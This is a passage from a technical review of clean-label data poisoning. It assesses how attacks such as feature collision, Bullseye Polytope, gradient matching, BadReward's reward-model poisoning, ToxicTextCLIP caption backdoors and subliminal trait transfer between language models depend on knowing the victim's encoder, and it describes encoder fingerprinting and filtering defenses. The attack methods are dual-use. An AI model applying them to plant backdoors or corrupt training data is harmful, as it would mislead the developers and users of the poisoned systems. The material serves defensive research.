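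In the original experiments, the victim's pretraining and fine-tuning data overlapped. Real transfer learning usually adapts a network to new data, so in a more realistic test the victim was pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Three attacks became less effective, but Convex Polytope's success rate rose to 100%. A feature extractor that wasn't trained on the CIFAR-10 classes may separate them less cleanly, making the target easier to misclassify.

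The size of the dataset matters even when the share of poisons stays at 1%. As the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while that of Turner and colleagues' backdoor rose from 6% to 92%. The percentage of poisons therefore doesn't describe an attacker's resources well enough to compare attacks. The benchmark's training set of 2,500 images also happens to suit Convex Polytope. Under the benchmark's other conditions, the attack did best at this size, succeeding 33% of the time, and fell to 4% with 50,000 images.

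The original papers' choice of classes, however, did not inflate their results in this test. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker wanted airplanes labelled as frogs, compared with 92% for random pairs of classes. Convex Polytope succeeded 83% of the time for frogs and ships, compared with 88% for random pairs.

### One surrogate or many

Aghakhani and colleagues point out that the benchmark gives the attacker only one model, whereas they designed Bullseye Polytope to use many. They tested the benchmark's published poisons on a ResNet-18 with different weights from the attacker's ResNet-18. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 85% on the attacker's own model. Its success rate was 8% on a ResNet-34 and 6% on a ResNet-50. With a single surrogate, then, knowing the victim's architecture helps the attacker little without the actual weights.

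Using several surrogates helps, as the benchmark's own appendix shows. The next table gives black-box success rates in the CIFAR-10 transfer test.

| Attack | One surrogate, 50 poisons | Several surrogates, 50 poisons | One surrogate, 250 poisons | Several surrogates, 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 7% | 19.5% | 17% | 69% |
| Convex Polytope | 8% | 22% | 5% | 37% |

The 69% is the highest black-box success rate for transfer learning in the benchmark paper, and the oldest of the triggerless attacks achieved it. But the 250 poisons are all the images of the base class in this test, so the attacker would have to supply, for example, every frog picture in the victim's dataset. The surrogates also probably included some of the victims' architectures, because Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained only three architectures on CIFAR-100 and the black-box victims use two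 of them.

The benchmark also favors the attacker because every network in its CIFAR-10 transfer test was trained on the same CIFAR-100 images. In the original Bullseye Polytope paper, the attack did about half as well when the surrogates and victims shared no training images.

### Is a low success rate enough?

An attacker may not need a high success rate. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

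$$1-(1-0.085)^{10}\approx 0.59$$

The attempts will rarely be independent, though, because some targets are much easier to attack than others. If 17% of attempts succeed against half of the targets and none succeed against the other half, the average success rate is still 8.5%. But the chance that at least one of ten attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds falls to 42%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

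Xu and colleagues scored each test image by how often networks trained on clean data labelled it correctly during training, then attacked the images with the highest and lowest scores. In the benchmark's transfer-learning setting, with a white-box attacker, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the hardest images to classify and 49.8% of the easiest. With gradient matching against victims trained from scratch, the rates for airplanes were 94% and 47%.

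Using more poisons doesn't remove the difference. In one test, raising their share of the training set from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on easily classified images only from 64% to 73%. However, the scores failed to predict which targets were vulnerable on TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class.

The average therefore understates the danger from an attacker who would profit from any one of many errors and can choose the easiest, but overstates the danger from one who needs a particular error on an image that networks recognise reliably.

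Repeated attempts also require the victim to train again on new data each time and the attacker to find out whether the attack worked. Attacking many targets in a single training run avoids waiting for the victim to retrain but needs more poisons. At 25 poisons per target, 20 unrelated targets would require 500 of the benchmark's 2,500 images.

### When the target looks different

Targeting one exact image suits an attacker who will submit that image as a file, but two photographs of the same car are never quite identical. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether attacks still work on a changed image by flipping the target left to right after the attacker had made the poisons. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%.

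The flip may exaggerate the problem, because the victims in this test had trained without flipped images and were less likely to treat the two versions alike. The attacker also did not prepare for other views. Aghakhani and colleagues did, by aiming Bullseye Polytope at five photographs of a car. When the victim froze the extractor, this attack succeeded on 49.56% of the views that the attacker had not used, over 16 percentage points more than when it was aimed at one photograph. Their test covered only the 14 cars, out of 20, that clean networks recognised from more than 90% of angles, so ordinary errors do not explain most of the successes.

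Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, extended this to victims who train from scratch. Their attacker has some pictures of a car, or of several birds of one species, and wants the victim to misclassify other pictures of that car or species. They adapted gradient matching by multiplying its usual objective by the squared distance between the two gradients:

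$$\|g_t-g_p\|^2\left(1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}\right)$$

Here $g_t$ is the average gradient that would train the model to give the attacker's pictures the wrong label, and $g_p$ is the average gradient of the poisons. If $g_t=(4,3)$, poison gradients of $(1,1)$ and $(4,4)$ both score about 0.01 under the original objective, because they point in the same direction. Their squared distances from $g_t$ are 13 and 1, so they score about 0.13 and 0.01 under the new objective, which favours the second, whose length is also close to that of $g_t$.

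With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 16/255, this attack succeeded on 90% of unseen views of cars and 71% of unseen birds when the attacker and victim both used a ResNet-18. Ordinary gradient matching reached 82% and 60%. Poisons made on a VGG11 also worked against other architectures, succeeding on 80% of car views with a ResNet-18 victim, 74% with a MobileNet-V2 and 61% with LeViT-384, which uses attention layers.

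These black-box rates are far above those in the common benchmark, but the attacker had several advantages. The attacker knew the victim's whole training set, retrained the surrogate on the poisoned data, could change pixels by twice as much, and used VGG11 because its poisons transferred best. Under the benchmark's own conditions, with one known target and a budget of 8/255, Chen and colleagues averaged 38% with one surrogate and 46% with four, well above the 26% that gradient matching scored in 2021. All four surrogates were ResNet-18s, and success on VGG11 stayed at about 20%.

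The attack also depended on guessing how the victim trains. When the attacker prepared for random crops and flips but the victim didn't use them, success on cars fell from 90% to 34%. It was 79% when neither side used them. Heavy JPEG compression of the training images stopped the attack almost completely, but also cut the victim's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 84%.

### What real attackers can know and change

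*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that poisoning occurs in practice, though attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents. This doesn't show how many attackers use clean-label methods. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) lists unrealistic assumptions about the attacker among the field's main open problems. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that lower overall accuracy, still finds that too few poisoning attacks have been tested under realistic conditions.

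*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how organisations obtain their models and data. It surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, mostly in Europe and North America. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tune third-party models and 24.3% use no third-party models. Transfer learning is therefore a realistic setting for an attack. But a third-party model isn't necessarily public, and an attacker would also have to find out which one the victim uses. The 48.1% figure also doesn't separate respondents who freeze the extractor from those who update every layer, and that difference decides whether many of these attacks work.

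The finished models are harder to get. Three-quarters of the respondents said outsiders had no access to the model, and 48.1% said outsiders couldn't query it. So an attacker might have the victim's starting weights and still be unable to check whether the poisoning worked.

In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said that third parties couldn't access their training data, while 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. But passive poisoning doesn't require access, because the victim collects the poisons. Among respondents with inaccessible data, 47.1% used no data from public sources, but 10% got more than three-quarters of their data from such sources. Grosse and colleagues criticise poisoning research for assuming that attackers can alter 10–30% of the data. This criticism applies less to the triggerless attacks in the benchmark, which alter about 1% or less.

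Poisoning even 1% of the training set can be a lot if all the poisons must come from one class, because in CIFAR-10 that is 10% of the class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied about 8 results on average, ranging from 5 for "frog" to 14 for "dog". An attacker who controlled the largest source for one class could therefore poison about 8% of that class on average, slightly less than the benchmark allows.

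A given percentage of one class is a smaller share of the whole dataset when there are more classes. With ten equal classes, 10% of one class is 1% of the data, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.01%. In the ImageNet experiment where gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time, the attacker poisoned 0.05% of the images, which amounts to about half of a class. Some backdoors need much less. *Narcissus* and Checkerboard each worked on CIFAR-10 with at most 25 poisons, or 0.5% of the target class, although Checkerboard needed 40% of the class on larger images.

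An attacker who buys lapsed domains, as described at the start, might control 0.01% of the images in a very large dataset. But those images would show many different things, and if the dataset pairs each web address with a fixed caption, a clean-label attacker could use only the addresses whose captions fit the base class.

Most triggerless experiments also replace clean images with poisoned versions. An attacker who takes over a lapsed domain could do this, but one who uploads pictures to a photo-sharing site can only add to the victim's data. Xu and colleagues note that replacement is easier for the attacker because it removes clean examples that would otherwise counteract the poisons.

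Human inspection is a weaker obstacle. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators examined the results of 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that altered the images but left the labels correct.

The table below lists the main assumptions behind the published success rates. Its comparisons come from different experiments, so the effect sizes can't be added or ranked.

| Assumption | What it gives the attacker | How often it plausibly holds |
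|---|---|---|
| The attacker has the victim's exact pretrained weights | 85% success for Bullseye Polytope, against 10% with the same architecture but other weights | When the victim reuses a public model that the attacker can identify; about half of surveyed practitioners fine-tune third-party models, not all of them public |
| The victim freezes the extractor | 85% for a white-box Bullseye Polytope attack on CIFAR-10, against 2.3% when the victim trains from scratch | Often when the victim has little data |
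| The surrogates learned from the victim's pretraining images | About double the success rate for Bullseye Polytope | For standard public datasets, but rarely for private ones |
| The attacker has several suitable surrogates | 69% for feature collision with 250 poisons, against 17% with one surrogate | Often, since many models are free to download, but the victim's architecture may be missing |
| The attacker guesses the victim's crops and flips correctly | 90% for the attack on unseen car views, against 34% for a wrong guess | Often, since crops and flips are standard |
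| The attacker knows the exact target image | 92% for feature collision, against 7% when the image is flipped | For files the attacker submits, but rarely for objects that a camera will photograph |
| The attacker can choose an easy target | 95% for a white-box Bullseye Polytope attack, against 50% on hard targets | When any of many possible errors would be useful |
| The attacker controls about a tenth of the base class | Enough poisons for the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests | In small collections with few classes, but rarely in large ones |
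| The attacker may exceed a budget of 8/255 | 92% for feature collision, against 7% within the budget; 88% against 80% for Convex Polytope | When nobody inspects the images closely |
| For a backdoor, the attacker can alter both training data and test inputs | The ability to plant the trigger and use it | Direct access to both is rare, at 4.7% of surveyed practitioners; poisoning public sources makes it more common |

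## Do widely shared models such as CLIP make the attacker's assumption easier to meet?

Feature collision works best when the attacker has the victim's exact weights, which they can download if the victim reuses a public model. Shafahi and colleagues assumed such reuse in 2018, when ImageNet classifiers such as Inception were popular. The assumption is more plausible if many systems now share a few large encoders such as CLIP's. Developers use these encoders in classifiers and in chatbots that accept pictures, and to train image generators.

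The benefit to the attacker depends on how often they guess the encoder correctly. In the common benchmark on CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time with the victim's own frozen extractor and 8.5% of the time with a different one. If the attacker guesses correctly with probability $q$, their overall success rate is

$$0.85\,q+0.085\,(1-q)$$

An attacker who guesses at random among six equally popular encoders would succeed about 21% of the time, compared with about 77% for one who can identify the victim's encoder nine times out of ten. Both figures assume that the victim leaves the encoder frozen.

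### Finding out which encoder a system uses

An attacker can use feature collision itself to identify the extractor. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, start with an ordinary photograph $x$ and a list of public extractors. For each extractor $F_j$ on the list, they look for a second image with the same features:

$$x'=\arg\min_{\tilde x}\;\|F_j(\tilde x)-F_j(x)\|_2$$

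The second image doesn't have to look like anything, so the search starts from plain grey and has no perturbation budget. The attacker then sends both images to the victim's system. If the system uses $F_j$, its last layers receive nearly the same features for both images and usually return the same label. With any other extractor, the labels usually differ. The attacker repeats this with many photographs and picks the extractor with the most matching pairs.

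Chen and colleagues tested 126 classifiers built on seven frozen public extractors and identified the right extractor every time. For most classifiers, they saw only the top label. Two of the extractors were AlexNets trained by different organisations, so the method can distinguish sets of weights as well as architectures. Fifty pairs per candidate, or 700 queries in all, were enough. When the true extractor was not on the list, the method correctly gave no answer for 13 of 18 classifiers.

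Its accuracy fell to 66% when victims discarded the extractor's last two blocks of layers, and it generally fell as victims fine-tuned more of the network. However, victims who make these changes are also harder to poison by feature collision.

This identification method works because image pairs made to collide in one network seldom collide in another. When the victim had built a 100-class classifier on VGG16, pairs made to collide in VGG19, a slightly deeper version of the same design, received matching labels only 4–13% of the time. The figure was 66–86% for classifiers that separated dogs from cats, but with two labels many pairs match by chance. An attacker who uses a similar network instead of the victim's own therefore loses most of the advantage of a public encoder, but can use the same lack of transfer to find out which network the victim used.

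The attacker must also make the poisons before the victim trains, when there is no finished model to query. They could test the current version of a product and poison the data for the next one, but that only helps if the developer keeps the same encoder. Many of the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed also don't let outsiders query their models.

### "CLIP" is several networks

An attacker who knows that a system uses CLIP may still not know which weights it has. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) covers six vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The LLaVA models use a version of CLIP's encoder for images 336 pixels wide, Idefics3 uses a different encoder called SigLIP, and the Qwen models use encoders trained by their own developers. None of the six uses the standard 224-pixel version of that CLIP encoder. Collisions made on the 224-pixel version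 might also work on the 336-pixel version, but the attacker wouldn't have the exact weights of any of the six models.

Although the encoders vary, an attacker could still extract features from each model's own encoder, as the researchers did. But the attacker would have to choose one system to attack or make poisons that work on several encoders at once, because poisons made for the standard CLIP encoder wouldn't be a white-box attack on all of them.

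Recent fingerprinting methods for image encoders also don't give the attacker enough information. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate*, a 2026 paper, compares two encoders by how similarly they arrange the same images. Pairs from the same family scored higher than unrelated pairs about 92% of the time, but the comparison couldn't identify an encoder's exact parent. Knowing the family isn't enough for a collision, because even the right architecture helps little without the right weights.

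### Identifying generators and text encoders

Researchers have had more success with other kinds of model. In *CSF*, Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026) trace a fine-tuned image generator back to the public model it came from, using only the generator's pictures. They request unusual combinations, such as a dangerous nocturnal animal in a city, and count which animals appear. The generator's original training determines which animals it tends to produce, and fine-tuning rarely changes this because such combinations rarely occur in the fine-tuning data. They matched all 13 fine-tuned generators they tested to the correct family out of six, using 42 prompts with 30 pictures each, at a cost of about $50 per model.

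*The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) identifies the encoder behind a text search system. The encoder turns each passage and each question into a vector, and the system returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The researchers tested 53 encoders and gave the attacker access to 19 of them. The attacker had to name the encoder in use or report that it wasn't one of the 19.

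When the system shows its search results, the attacker asks ordinary questions, collects the returned passages and checks which candidate encoder would have picked the same ones. When the system shows only an answer that a language model wrote from the passages, the attacker designs questions that bring up a chosen topic with one encoder but not with others. Garra and colleagues identified the encoder correctly every time from full rankings, 94.3% of the time from the top three results in no particular order, and 92.5% of the time from written answers.

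Keeping the encoder's name secret therefore gives a search system little protection. But identifying the encoder most directly helps attacks that insert misleading passages into the collection being searched, and these work even if the victim never trains on the passages. The result shows that attackers can identify a shared encoder, but it doesn't show that they can poison a model trained on top of it.

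### Honest labels that corrupt a reward model

*BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of feature collision against a modern shared encoder. The attack exploits the way developers tune image generators to people's tastes. Annotators choose the better of two images for the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the generator to produce images the reward model scores highly. Duan and colleagues say reward models commonly build on CLIP or BLIP, another public model that relates images to text.

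In their first version, from June 2025, the reward model consisted of a frozen CLIP encoder with a small trainable network on top. If $r(p,x)$ is the score for image $x$ and prompt $p$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big)$$

where $x_w$ is the image that the annotator preferred, $x_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. The loss falls when the preferred image gets a higher score than the rejected one.

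Suppose the attacker wants the generator to add glasses whenever a prompt contains the word "old". They take a good picture of an old man without glasses and perturb it until its CLIP features nearly match those of a man with glasses. They then submit it for annotation alongside a worse picture, and the annotators correctly prefer the good one. The reward model receives only the CLIP features, so it learns to score glasses highly when the prompt contains "old", and the generator learns to add them.

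This is the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues, with a preference in place of a class label. The network on top of CLIP isn't linear, but the poisoned image and the picture with glasses still get nearly the same reward if small changes in the features cause only small changes in the reward.

The first version tested this with 3% of the preference data poisoned. When the attacker openly submitted pictures with glasses and controlled the labels, 92–100% of the generator's test images for "old" showed glasses, depending on which model had made the attacker's pictures. With collisions, the range was 73–83%. Hiding the concept therefore lowered the attacker's success rate, but by much less than using the wrong extractor usually does.

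### Results of the revised attack

In a later revision, Duan and colleagues attacked two newer generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They poisoned 2% of the preference data and limited pixel changes to 8/255, the same limit as in the common benchmark. They also tested two ways of training the generator, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the generator produces images and a reward model scores them. DPO trains the generator on the preferred and rejected images without a separate reward model.

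The table gives the percentage of images that contained the attacker's concept when the prompt contained the trigger. Three judges decided by majority vote whether each image contained the concept.

| Trigger and concept | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, blood | 3.13 | 51.56 | 60.94 | 4.69 | 40.63 | 92.58 |
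| Attractive, black skin | 2.34 | 87.50 | 52.38 | 1.56 | 87.50 | 67.58 |
| CEO, bald | 4.76 | 53.91 | 62.50 | 9.38 | 92.19 | 64.84 |
| Fruit, strawberry | 9.38 | 78.91 | 85.94 | 6.25 | 96.88 | 89.84 |
| Cat, anime style | 3.91 | 82.81 | 53.13 | 0.00 | 15.62 | 1.95 |
| Old, eyeglasses | 26.56 | 96.88 | 84.38 | 7.81 | 92.19 | 87.50 |

The attack worked in nearly every case, even where it had to reverse the reward model's original scoring. For example, clean reward models scored bloody accident scenes lower than bloodless ones, and poisoned models scored them higher.

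The exception was anime-style cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Duan and colleagues suggest that the generator hardly ever produces them, since the clean model produced none in 256 images. Reinforcement learning can only reward images that the generator sometimes produces, so a corrupted reward model isn't always enough, even when the collision has worked.

The researchers also checked whether people would give the poisoned images the labels the attacker needs. In a blind test, three annotators compared each of 120 poisoned images with its worse alternative. They preferred the poisoned image in 91.67% of pairs and flagged only 0.83% of the poisoned images as suspicious. The study was small, but the researchers tested the clean-label condition directly instead of assuming that a pixel limit guarantees it.

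These results still depend on knowing the encoder. The paper's first version described the attacker as having no knowledge of the reward model, although the attacker's collisions and the victim's reward model both used CLIP. The revised version lists as a limitation that the attack needs access to the reward model's encoder or, for DPO, the victim's vision encoder.

The paper's main transfer tests don't remove this limitation. They vary the generator that makes the attacker's pictures and the generator that the victim trains, but they don't test collisions made on one encoder against a reward model that uses another. If collisions transfer as badly here as they do between image classifiers, a developer could defeat poisons made for CLIP by switching to a different encoder.

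### Earlier attacks on generators and vision-language models

Before BadReward, Shan, Ding and colleagues used feature matching against image generators in *Nightshade* (2024), which they presented partly as a way for artists to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. They perturb a picture of a dog, captioned as a dog, until a generator's image encoder gives it the features of a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for dogs. Because the encoder comes with the generator, an attacker who identifies the generator's public base model, as Lee and colleagues do, could also learn which encoder to use.

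*Shadowcast* (2024), by Yuancheng Xu and colleagues, applies the same idea to vision-language models. Its poisons are accurately captioned pictures, perturbed so that their features resemble those of a different subject. The model learns to apply the caption to that other subject, so it might describe junk food as healthy. As with feature collision on classifiers, the perturbation has to work on the victim's encoder, and *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* shows across six models how much those encoders can differ.

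In Duan and colleagues' revised comparison, generators trained in the ordinary way on Nightshade's poisoned data produced the attacker's concept in 44–94% of images. A newer attack called B² did better in all 12 combinations of goal and generator. But according to the paper, the poisoned images for both attacks directly contained the concept, so the comparison doesn't show how well Nightshade's hidden feature matching works on current generators.

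By the researchers' count, BadReward beat the better of these two attacks in seven of the 12 combinations and tied in one. That count uses whichever of DPO and GRPO worked better in each combination, but the victim chooses the training method. If the two methods are counted separately, BadReward did better in eight of 24 comparisons and tied in one. Its advantage is that nobody has to accept a visibly suspicious image or a false label, not that it succeeds consistently more often.

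### Poisoning CLIP itself

When a developer trains a new CLIP model, the attacker has no finished encoder to copy. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's public CLIP model to attack such a developer, but it poisoned the captions instead of perturbing the images. The attacker's model had a transformer image encoder (ViT-B/32), while the victim trained a CLIP model with a convolutional one (ResNet-50) on a million image-caption pairs.

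The attacker wanted the new model to match one photograph to the wrong class, such as "boat", so they paired it with 35 captions about boats. This isn't strictly clean-label poisoning, because anyone comparing the photograph with its caption can see that they don't match. But the captions read naturally, and web datasets contain many inaccurate ones.

The attacker uses the public CLIP model to choose captions. A caption such as "a boat on a calm lake" describes a boat and a background. The attacker removes a few words at a time to find the part that describes the background, then measures how closely CLIP associates that part with boats. Boats are more closely associated with lakes than with kitchens, so captions with lakes are more useful. Another network, guided by CLIP's features, rewrites the best captions to produce more.

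On one dataset, this attack succeeded for 23 of 24 target photographs (95.83%), compared with 62.5% for an earlier method that reused existing captions. On a noisier dataset, the rates were 91.67% and 66.67%. Removing either the selection step or the rewriting step lowered success on the first dataset to between 83% and 88%, so both steps contributed.

Yao and colleagues also planted backdoors by adding a trigger phrase to captions of other classes and pairing those captions with pictures of boats. After training, any search containing the phrase should return boats. With a whole sentence as the trigger, the success rate for the top result was 98.68% on the first dataset, compared with 64.41% when the attacker chose the captions at random.

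The attacker didn't know the victim's architecture or weights, but this is weak evidence that image collisions transfer between CLIP encoders. The surrogate only has to represent what a caption means, and two very different networks can both associate lakes with boats. But a collision transfers only if both networks respond similarly to a faint pattern of pixels.

### Collisions in recorded speech

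*DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer for attacks on speech classifiers, which recognise spoken commands, speakers or emotions. The method is similar to the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, in which examples of the target class are altered to have nearly the same features as triggered examples of another class. Here the trigger is a sound hidden in a recording.

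The usual forward step needs the model's weights to compute gradients. Huang and colleagues replace this step with a second network, trained by reinforcement learning. This network takes the current recording's features and the desired ones, and outputs a proposed change to the recording. It is rewarded for bringing the features closer together, keeping the change small, and keeping the recording in its original class according to the model. Once trained, it can make poisons using only the output of the model's final feature layer.

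With 0.8% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 88–91% of the time when the attacker and victim used the same model. It succeeded 77–84% of the time when the attacker made the poisons on one of two other architectures and the victim used a ResNet-50. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell far more in the image benchmark.

That contrast doesn't show that speech encoders are interchangeable. The transfer test used one dataset of short commands, and the attacker could add a trigger at test time. The paper also assumes that the attacker can alter the training data and influence the training process, which is more access than someone uploading a few recordings would have. The attack needs no gradients, but it does need the model's features, which a service that returns only a label doesn't provide.

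Some services do return features. OpenAI, for example, sells access to text encoders without releasing their weights. If the same approach worked on such encoders, an attacker could pay to use a widely shared private model and target it. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but it would extend the argument about shared models to ones the public can't download.

### Shared base models in language models

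Sharing starting weights can also make language models vulnerable. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through apparently unrelated data. For example, a student trained on lists of random numbers written by a teacher that likes owls can come to like owls too. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues note in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that the effect almost disappeared when the researchers trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o.

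A simplified calculation shows why shared weights could matter. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and a small change $\Delta$ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher, using squared error, its weights move in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. This direction satisfies

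$$\Delta\cdot J^{\top}J\Delta=\|J\Delta\|^2\geq 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the input is unrelated to owls. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the result can have either sign. Real language models learn from sampled words over many steps, so this explains the tendency but does not guarantee it.

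In a feature collision, the attacker chooses a target and uses the encoder's weights to calculate how each pixel should change. In subliminal learning, the attacker gives a teacher model the trait and collects its output, without optimising any example against the student. The student's weights also have to change for it to acquire the trait, whereas a collision works best when the victim's encoder doesn't change at all.

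Both depend on knowing which base model the victim uses. *READER* (2026) describes black-box tests that compare a language model's answers with those of possible base models, but such a test would still have to distinguish closely related versions. A shared base may not always be necessary, because Draganov and colleagues report an attack that transferred attitudes between different models, including from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1.

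### Which systems meet the assumption

Feature collision is best suited to victims who freeze a public encoder and train a small model on top of it using images from outsiders. Reward models built on CLIP fit this description, and so do many classifiers trained on only a few examples per class. The attacker still has to get enough images into the right class, or enough preference pairs into the annotation queue. In BadReward's first version, the poisoned share was 3% of 13,000 pairs, or 390 pairs, which is feasible for someone who can submit images for annotation but not for someone who controls a few web pages.

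An open vision-language model partly meets the attacker's assumption even if its developers trained the encoder themselves, because anyone who has the model can inspect the encoder. The rest of the assumption depends on whether the next developer keeps that encoder frozen while fine-tuning.

Updating the encoder doesn't guarantee safety, because poisons matched to the target at several layers can survive gentle fine-tuning on a small dataset. CLIP's popularity doesn't make the attacker's assumption hold for a developer who trains a new encoder from random weights, or for a company that keeps both its encoder and its features private.

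## How can defenders use a feature extractor against these attacks?

In feature collision, the attacker perturbs a dog picture until its features lie among those of fish, while the picture keeps the label "dog". This mismatch isn't visible in the picture itself, but a defender can detect it by computing the picture's features. A victim who freezes a pretrained extractor can use that same extractor for the check, because the poison has to collide in it to work. A poison that transfers badly may keep features close to those of other dog pictures and go undetected, but then it is also unlikely to move the decision boundary near the target.

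The defender has to compute the features before training the extractor on the suspect images. Training on those images can move a poison's features back among those of its own class, so that the poison no longer looks misplaced. The features moved this way when Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned every layer.

### Letting the neighbours vote

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to filter the training set using extracted features. For each training image, the defender finds the $k$ other training images with the nearest features and takes the most common label among them. If that label differs from the image's own, the defender discards the image. The victim then trains on the remaining images.

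Suppose each picture has a single feature. Four fish have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, four dogs have 10, 11, 12 and 13, and two poisons labelled "dog" have 1.4 and 1.6.

| $k$ | Neighbours of each poison | What the filter discards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other poison | The fish at 1 and 2, but neither poison |
| 3 | The other poison and two fish | Both poisons and all four fish |
| 5 | The other poison and four fish | Only the two poisons |

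With $k=3$, every fish has both poisons among its three nearest neighbours, so the majority label differs from its own. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ above twice the number of poisons, so that the poisons can't form a majority in any neighbourhood. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues suggest a value between one and two times the size of the largest class. Much larger values bring in too many images from other classes, and the filter starts to discard clean data.

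Tests of the filter on CIFAR-10 used only attacks that had succeeded without it. The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. Against Convex Polytope, with fine-tuning sets of 500 images, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded after filtering, and accuracy in the Convex Polytope test stayed at about 94%.

### Measuring the distance from the class centre

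Centroid filtering works on one class at a time. The defender averages the features of all the images labelled "dog" to find the centre of the class, then discards a fixed share of the images farthest from it. In the example, the centre is at about 8.2. Both poisons are more than 6.5 from the centre and every real dog is within 4.9, so discarding the farthest third removes both poisons and no real dogs.

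An attacker can defeat this filter by adding more poisons to move the centre. With six poisons around 1.5, the centre would be at 5.5. The poisons would be about 4 from the centre and every real dog at least 4.5, so the filter would discard the real dogs first.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested both filters on Bullseye Polytope, which centres the target among several poisons. Five of the 500 fine-tuning images (1%) were poisons, and the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without a filter. The neighbour vote stopped it completely with $k=10$, but discarded about 26 images (5%). The centroid filter had to discard 50 images (10%) to bring the success rate down to 0.25%. Bullseye Polytope withstood weak filtering better than Convex Polytope, succeeding 20.5% of the time with $k=1$, compared with 6.75% for Convex Polytope.

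With ten poisons, the neighbour vote needed $k=22$ and discarded about 31 images to cut the attack's success rate to 0.25%, while the centroid filter had to discard 100. With 25 poisons, half the size of a class in this test, using the centroid filter to discard 40% of the data lowered the success rate only from 75% to 70%. Fewer clean images were left to counteract the remaining poisons.

### When the vote fails

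The vote works only if the target's class has more images near the target than the attacker has poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the filter when they outnumbered the images in the target's class. Peri and colleagues found that with $k=100$, their filter became less reliable when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. They fixed this by copying the images in small classes until all classes were the same size, which gives the real images more votes.

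Copying doesn't help if the target belongs to none of the victim's classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no flower class, label photographs of flowers as ships. The poisons were therefore not surrounded by images from any single other class. With $k=50$, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required $k$ above 150, which meant discarding more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean.

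Poisons can also work while their features stay within their own class. Gradient matching chooses perturbations for their effect on the weights, so the poisons' features don't have to approach the target's. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) allowed up to 500 poisons. The vote caught only 31 from gradient matching and discarded 464 clean images. The attack's success rate still fell from 65% to 3%, but accuracy also fell from 92.3% to 86.3%. Losing 1% of the images should cause a far smaller drop in accuracy, so something other than the filtering probably changed.

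In the same comparison, the filter removed 431 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but the attack succeeded 25% of the time. Hong and colleagues used $k=500$, which is too low for 500 poisons under Peri and colleagues' rule.

None of these tests used an attacker who knew about the filter. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could place extra poisons close to the existing ones, to win the vote or shift the centre of the class.

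### Comparing images with verified examples

A defender who has already found a few poisons can look for images that resemble them, whether or not those images have left their class. The method in *SAGE*, from October 2026, starts with a small set $G$ of training images that an expert has checked. For CIFAR-10, this set holds two clean images from each class and two poisons, 22 in all. Every other image $i$ gets the score

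$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the image's feature vector, $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, and $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar examples dominate. The defender discards images that score 0.5 or more.

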